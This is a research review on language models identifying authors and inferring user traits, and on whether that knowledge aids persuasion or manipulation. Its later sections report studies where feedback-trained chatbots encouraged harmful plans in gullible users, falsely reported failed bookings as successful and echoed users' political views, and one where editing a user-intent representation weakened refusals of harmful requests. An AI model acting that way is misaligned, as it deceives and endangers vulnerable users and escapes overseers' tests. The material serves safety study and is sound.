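In April 2026, Kelsey Piper tested for The Argument whether language models could identify her from her writing without searching. Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished column, while ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers. Claude also identified her from a report on a pupil's schoolwork, a college application essay from 15 years earlier and, with about 500 words, a fantasy novel. A friend got the same result on his own computer, so Piper's account details do not explain it.

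The model failed to identify friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names. But when given one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it guessed Piper and another member of the channel. Piper suspects that friends pick up each other's writing habits. A reader suggested instead that the model had learned to associate this guessing game with Piper, which could explain why it guessed her but not why it guessed her friends.

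Others soon tried the test on themselves. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, reports that Opus 4.7 reliably recognized a writer with only a very minor online presence. In Järviniemi's *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, the model gave the right name about half the time from short messages translated from Finnish. Translation removes much of a writer's style, but these messages discussed truesight and one mentioned a list of Finns, so their subject matter considerably reduced the number of likely authors.

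Results for the later Opus 4.8 are mixed. In the discussion of *Claude doesn't know who you are*, one well-known writer reports that it succeeded on 500 words of a forthcoming post, though not consistently. Another participant found it worse than Opus 4.7 on a small set of samples. Someone who replied to the first writer suspects that these results depend largely on the details of chat training.

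No standard test has yet replaced such reports. *Truesight* proposes one, TruesightBench, which would score trait inference separately from picking an author out of a list. It would compare results for recruited authors, whose writing no model has seen, with results for public authors, and repeat the tests on paraphrased text. When the proposal appeared in early 2026, its author did not expect to start work on the benchmark for at least a year.

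### The dispute over pseudonymity

Commenting on eggsyntax's post in 2024, gwern warned that publishing little does not make a pseudonym safe. Anyone with samples of a suspect's writing could show them to a model alongside the anonymous text, and the authorities can demand private emails to get such samples. gwern expected pseudonymity to fail within a few years. eggsyntax replied that only a minority of people have enough text in the training data for a model to identify them, and that the risk to everyone else depends on who is looking for them and with what resources.

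The tests on Piper's friends support eggsyntax's view, because the model had little of their public writing to draw on and could not name them. But the results of Lermen and colleagues favour gwern's view, because finding some people now takes few resources. Their agent relied on facts about the users' lives and careers, and did not need a large body of prose in the training data.

The podcast study roughly tests gwern's idea of comparing samples. Given about 200 words from an unknown speaker and 20 utterances from a known one, GPT-5-mini recognized 27.7% of true matches at a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of different speakers. Among 1,000 suspects, this would produce about ten false matches and usually miss the right person. An employer with three suspects would be in a much stronger position. With only 50 words from the unknown speaker, the equal error rate rose from 0.285 to 0.350,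 so publishing less text helps somewhat.

### Defences

AI companies could train their models to refuse to profile people, although a model can still make the inference when it refuses to share it. In 2023, Staab and colleagues found that Meta's models refused none of the researchers' requests and Google's refused 10.7%, often apparently because the comments touched on sensitive subjects.

Writers can also protect themselves by having a language model rewrite whatever they publish. Piper reluctantly mentions this defence, and gwern advised potential whistleblowers to use it. Rewriting disguises style, but a post that still mentions the author's job and city is still vulnerable to the kind of search that Lermen and colleagues ran.

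*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well rewriting text protects against trait inference. On a set of synthetic comments, GPT-4o inferred 71% of the authors' traits from the original text. An existing method has a model rewrite the text repeatedly, using feedback about what an attacker could still infer. With GPT-4o as the rewriter, this cut the attacker's accuracy to 26%. Yan and colleagues' own version, which also points the rewriter to the most revealing words, cut it to 27%. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as the rewriter, their version did better than the existing method, cutting accuracy to 28% compared with 39%.

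The rewriting protected some traits better than others. It cut Llama 2 13B's accuracy on location from 74% to 7%, but on income only from 51% to 41%. Accuracy on gender fell from 79% to 53%, about what guessing would achieve. The rewriting also made the text somewhat worse. An AI judge scored the result on whether it was readable, kept its meaning and avoided inventions, and gave it 81% or 87%, depending on which model did the rewriting.

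Yan and colleagues' second defence adds a string of characters to the text and tunes the string until the attacker's model refuses to answer. Together with rewriting, it reduced the accuracy of several open models from around 50% to below 5%, or to about 13 to 16% if the attacker guesses at random after each refusal. Tuning the string requires access to a model's token probabilities, so they could not apply this defence to closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini. An attacker who noticed the string could also delete it, leaving only the rewriting to protect the writer.

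## From guessing traits to manipulating people

eggsyntax worried less about privacy than about deception. *Language Models Model Us* compares a deceptive AI to a con artist running a long con. The con artist must keep the victim's trust for a long time, and one claim that the victim finds unbelievable may lose it for good. Staying believable through a complicated set of lies takes detailed knowledge of the person hearing them. eggsyntax's argument that language models could come to manipulate people in this way has four steps:

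1. Language models infer traits such as gender and education from text.
2. They also infer beliefs, personality and credulity.
3. This knowledge makes a model better at persuading or deceiving the person.
4. A misaligned model would use it for that purpose.

The dating profiles and the larger studies support the first claim for traits such as gender and education, but less clearly for age and sexuality. They provide little evidence about the other claims. eggsyntax used demographic traits only as a measurable stand-in for beliefs, personality and credulity.

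The post does give a reason to expect models to infer these as well. eggsyntax argues that moral and political beliefs affect what people write far more than demographics do, and that deeper traits, such as someone's stance toward the world, probably affect it even more. If so, training on text prediction should reward a model more for inferring these beliefs and traits than for inferring demographics. But a belief affects the text only when a related subject comes up, and someone can chat about cooking for months without revealing how easily they trust strangers.

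### A general measure of what a model knows about someone

eggsyntax wanted a measure that would not depend on a list of traits, and first proposed the inverse of average surprisal. In a later review, eggsyntax restated it as the fall in perplexity on a user's text as the model sees more of that user's other text, averaged across users and texts. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

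Suppose that Ana writes an email of 200 tokens, and that a model predicts it after reading different amounts of other text. The figures are invented:

| What the model has read first | Surprisal per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 bits | 16.0 |
| 1,000 tokens by Ana | 3.7 bits | 13.0 |
| 10,000 tokens by Ana | 3.5 bits | 11.3 |
| 10,000 tokens by someone else on the same subjects | 3.8 bits | 13.9 |

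Reading 10,000 tokens of Ana's writing saves 0.5 bits per token, or 100 bits over the whole email. But reading the other person's writing saves 40 bits, presumably because it introduces the subject matter. Only the remaining 60 bits reflect something particular to Ana. eggsyntax's definition does not include this comparison, so the measure would count knowledge of a topic as knowledge of a person.

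The restatement also deals with form letters, which the original version would score highly just because they are predictable. The restatement scores them at about zero, because reading more of the sender's letters barely changes the prediction.

The measure still has a weakness, because it treats all tokens alike. Ana's belief that her bank would never phone her might affect only a dozen words in a year of emails, so it would add almost nothing to the score, but a con artist would find it very useful to know.

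Nobody seems to have published this curve for a large chat model, though the nearest work has related aims. *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (Soni, Chitale and colleagues, 2025) argues for "human language models", which model the author as well as the text, and compares ways of representing authors with a model's internal states. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) instructs a model to read one conversation and describe how the user would typically act in others, without mentioning the topic. Leaving out the topic serves the same purpose as the last row of the table.

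### Tests of beliefs and attitudes

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) went beyond demographics. They showed about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts to three open chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and asked the models multiple-choice questions about the user. The questions covered 13 attributes, including political orientation, trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors, and whether the user was seeking the truth, confirmation or help persuading others.

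These are close to the traits that eggsyntax had in mind. But the study examined the models' beliefs about users without checking them against the users' own accounts, so it does not establish that a model can tell a trusting user from a sceptical one. The models also shared a default picture of the user as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned, although they were confident only about the good intentions. Holmov and colleagues attribute this default partly to the conversations they used.

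The study of Indian users' ChatGPT histories had people's own answers about how they would vote, and found that the histories revealed this better than search records did. But voting preference is very different from credulity, and there is no comparable test for credulity.

### Whether models use these inferences unprompted

A commenter on *Language Models Model Us* pointed out that a model's correct answer to a direct question about an author doesn't show whether the model uses that information when nobody asks. The network might infer the author's gender in its early layers and make the result available to all later processing, which would probably affect its behaviour generally. Alternatively, a specialized circuit might infer gender only when a prompt calls for it, or too late in the network for much else to use the result. The commenter suggested indirect tests, such as asking for a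 story whose main character has the same gender as a text's author.

eggsyntax's own idea was to add "This user is male" or "This user is female" to the text and see which sentence surprised the model less. This avoids a question, but it still makes gender the subject of the prediction. It would not show whether gender affects the model's advice on, say, a car repair.

**Reading the user model.** Another approach is to look inside a chat model for its user model, which is whatever it represents internally about the person it is talking to. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, which eggsyntax summarized in an addition to the post. They had a language model play users with particular ages, genders, levels of education and socioeconomic status. To check the conversations, they had GPT-4 identify the intended traits.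 It recognized the intended socioeconomic status in 95% of cases, the gender in 93% and the age in 88%.

They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that each read one property from a model's internal activations. The best probes were right 98% of the time on age, 94% on gender, 96% on education and 97% on socioeconomic status. The age probe scored higher than GPT-4, which is a reason for caution, since the probe may have learned how a language model caricatures a teenager or a pensioner.

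The researchers also tested the probes on 19 real people, who could watch the model's apparent beliefs about them change on a dashboard as they chatted. The probes' average accuracy rose from about 55% to 80% over the conversation. eggsyntax noted that people may have changed how they wrote once they saw the display. Users could also correct a belief. The software then altered the model's activations to match, and later replies followed the correction.

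Holmov and colleagues found a more general problem with artificial conversations. Following an earlier method, they trained probes on prompts that stated or strongly implied a trait. The probes' F1 score, averaged equally over the possible answers, was 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 at recovering the models' beliefs from natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the same task. They had the advantage of training on the same kind of target, but the other probes' drop is still large.

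*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce, 2025) came closest to the commenter's test. The researchers asked a model follow-up questions that it could answer only by assuming something about the user. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model suggests an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as living in Japan. The researchers call this a revealed belief. They trained a second model, the decoder, to answer questions about the user from the first model's activations.

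The researchers then had Llama 3.1 8B read real conversations between people and AI assistants from the PRISM dataset. The decoder matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked Llama directly. It matched Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time. So the activations contained assumptions that affected the replies but that Llama did not reliably report when asked. Those assumptions were often wrong. The test covered only gender because the researchers could not find neutral enough follow-up questions for other traits. When they asked for a story about the user, for instance, the main character was almost always female.

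**Editing the user model.** Holmov and colleagues tested whether changing a model's belief about the user changes its behaviour. One copy of a model read the conversation, and a learned matrix compressed its internal state into 128 numbers. A second copy saw only a question about the user. Another learned matrix added the numbers to its activations, and training adjusted both matrices until the second copy gave the same answers as a model that had read the conversation. The numbers were the second copy's only information about the user, so they had to encode the belief.

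The researchers could then edit the numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, pushing them toward a different trait changed the model's answers about that trait 78% of the time, compared with 21% for the same kind of edit to the raw activations and 13% for a random edit. Pushing the numbers also changed answers about other traits 37% of the time. It affected ordinary replies too. For example, lowering the user's apparent income led to cheaper travel suggestions.

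Llama refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but only 62% after Holmov and colleagues shifted its internal representation of the user's intent from adversarial to benign. Changing the user's apparent gender had no more effect than a random edit. The researchers conclude that refusal depends partly on how the model represents the user. Another possible explanation is that the direction they call "user intent" partly represents how harmful the request looks, since much of their training material consisted of adversarial prompts. Editing it would then change how the model interprets the request, even though the wording stayed the same.

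Larger models seem to adapt to users too. *User awareness in frontier models*, a 2026 Transluce study cited by Holmov and colleagues, found that frontier models change their behaviour based on who they infer the user is, and rarely mention it.

### Whether personal knowledge aids persuasion

The experiment most often cited for this claim is in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024). They recruited 820 Americans for short online debates on subjects such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

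When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds of its opponent agreeing more with it were 81.7% higher than in debates between two people without the data. If 30% of people would otherwise reach a given level of agreement, this increase would raise the figure to about 44%. Without the data, GPT-4's odds were 21.3% higher than those of human debaters, a difference that was not statistically significant. Human debaters did slightly worse with the data than without it, but this difference was not significant either.

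Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data isolates the effect of the data. The ratio of the two results is 1.817/1.213, or about 1.5, so the data raised the odds by about 50%. This difference was barely significant (p = 0.04), with 150 debates in each condition. The 81.7% figure also includes any advantage GPT-4 already had over people.

eggsyntax welcomed the study but pointed out that it supports only part of the argument. It suggests that a model becomes more persuasive when it has information about someone. It does not show that access to the person's writing has the same effect, because the participants supplied the information in a survey. A model that had to infer those six facts would get some of them wrong, and an argument tailored to the wrong person might do worse than a generic one.

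Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the conversation. The first put the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it into the model's instructions. The second trained models on past conversations that included such information, along with nine demographic and political details. In the third, a separate model with access to all these data chose the reply it predicted would persuade that participant most.

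On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Other changes made more difference:

| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalization | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence, rather than only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
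| A newer version of GPT-4o, compared with an older one | 3.50 |

Models given only the basic instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points, so personalization increased an already considerable effect by about 5%.

The two studies found benefits of different sizes. In the debates, participants moved toward their opponent by an average of 0.14 points on the five-point scale when GPT-4 had personal data, and slightly away in every other condition. The gap between GPT-4 with and without the data was therefore more than 0.14 points, or 3.5% of the scale's range, which is at least eight times the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found. Their estimate deserves more weight because it comes from a far larger sample and is much more precise. Of three earlier studies of tailored messages that Salvi and colleagues review, one found no significant benefit, one a slight benefit and one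 a clear benefit.

The larger study also comes closer to eggsyntax's question, because the written explanations gave models a sample of each person's reasoning. But neither study measures the full effect of personal information on persuasion. Models without personal data could still infer things from what participants wrote during the conversation, so both experiments compare models that had some information about a participant with models that had more. A more direct test would remove a model's representation of the user from its activations and see whether it became less persuasive.

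The bigger gap in the evidence is between persuasion and deception. A conversation of about nine minutes on a political issue has little in common with a long con. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month, which shows lasting influence but not a lie maintained over that time. They also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate, so a model can mislead many people with a flood of facts and falsehoods not tailored to anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders, but general skill at persuasion differs from exploiting knowledge of one person. The con-artist argument is about which lies a particular victim would accept, which none of these experiments measured.

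### Whether a model would exploit what it knows

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines how training could teach a model to exploit people without anyone intending it. Companies have an interest in training chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect. If some users reward harmful replies, the training will reinforce those replies.

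The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a safety-trained chat model. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Each round of training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the next round used new conversations. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. In another, the chatbot tried to book something for the user, but its booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure.

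When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged harmful plans. The booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of travelling. A chatbot that answered political questions inferred the user's opinion from the question and learned to agree with it, no matter how extreme it was.

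The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy chatbot's users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model received a short background on each user, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in the gameable users and gave the others appropriate advice. The same thing happened in a further test where the backgrounds did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

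Such selective behaviour is hard to detect. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 90% of its conversations with gameable users and never to anyone else. If gameable users make up 2% of all users, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about 18 harmful ones. A standard test that includes no such users would produce none. When 2% of the users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

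The remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model filter out harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer users away from booking instead.

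The results make the last step of eggsyntax's argument easier to accept in one respect, because they do not depend on the model having a secret long-term plan. Rewarding a model for approval was enough to make it treat vulnerable people differently. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, though such explanations may not reflect how it chose its replies. The strategic deceiver that eggsyntax describes would also have to hide its aims and keep its lies consistent, and this experiment did not test for either.

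A simulation can show that a training method can produce targeted manipulation and that particular safeguards fail to stop it under those conditions, but not how common the problem would be among real users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the backgrounds on request, so the cues to a user's character were probably clearer than in most real chats. The researchers also decided how gameable users would rate harmful advice. They call one setting unrealistic, but argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would give similar ratings.

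Williams and colleagues did not use real people, because repeated rounds of deployment would have been expensive and could have raised ethical problems. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. A model has less opportunity to target paid evaluators, because it usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate its answer. A chatbot can use what its users reveal in the current conversation, and in earlier ones if it has a memory feature.
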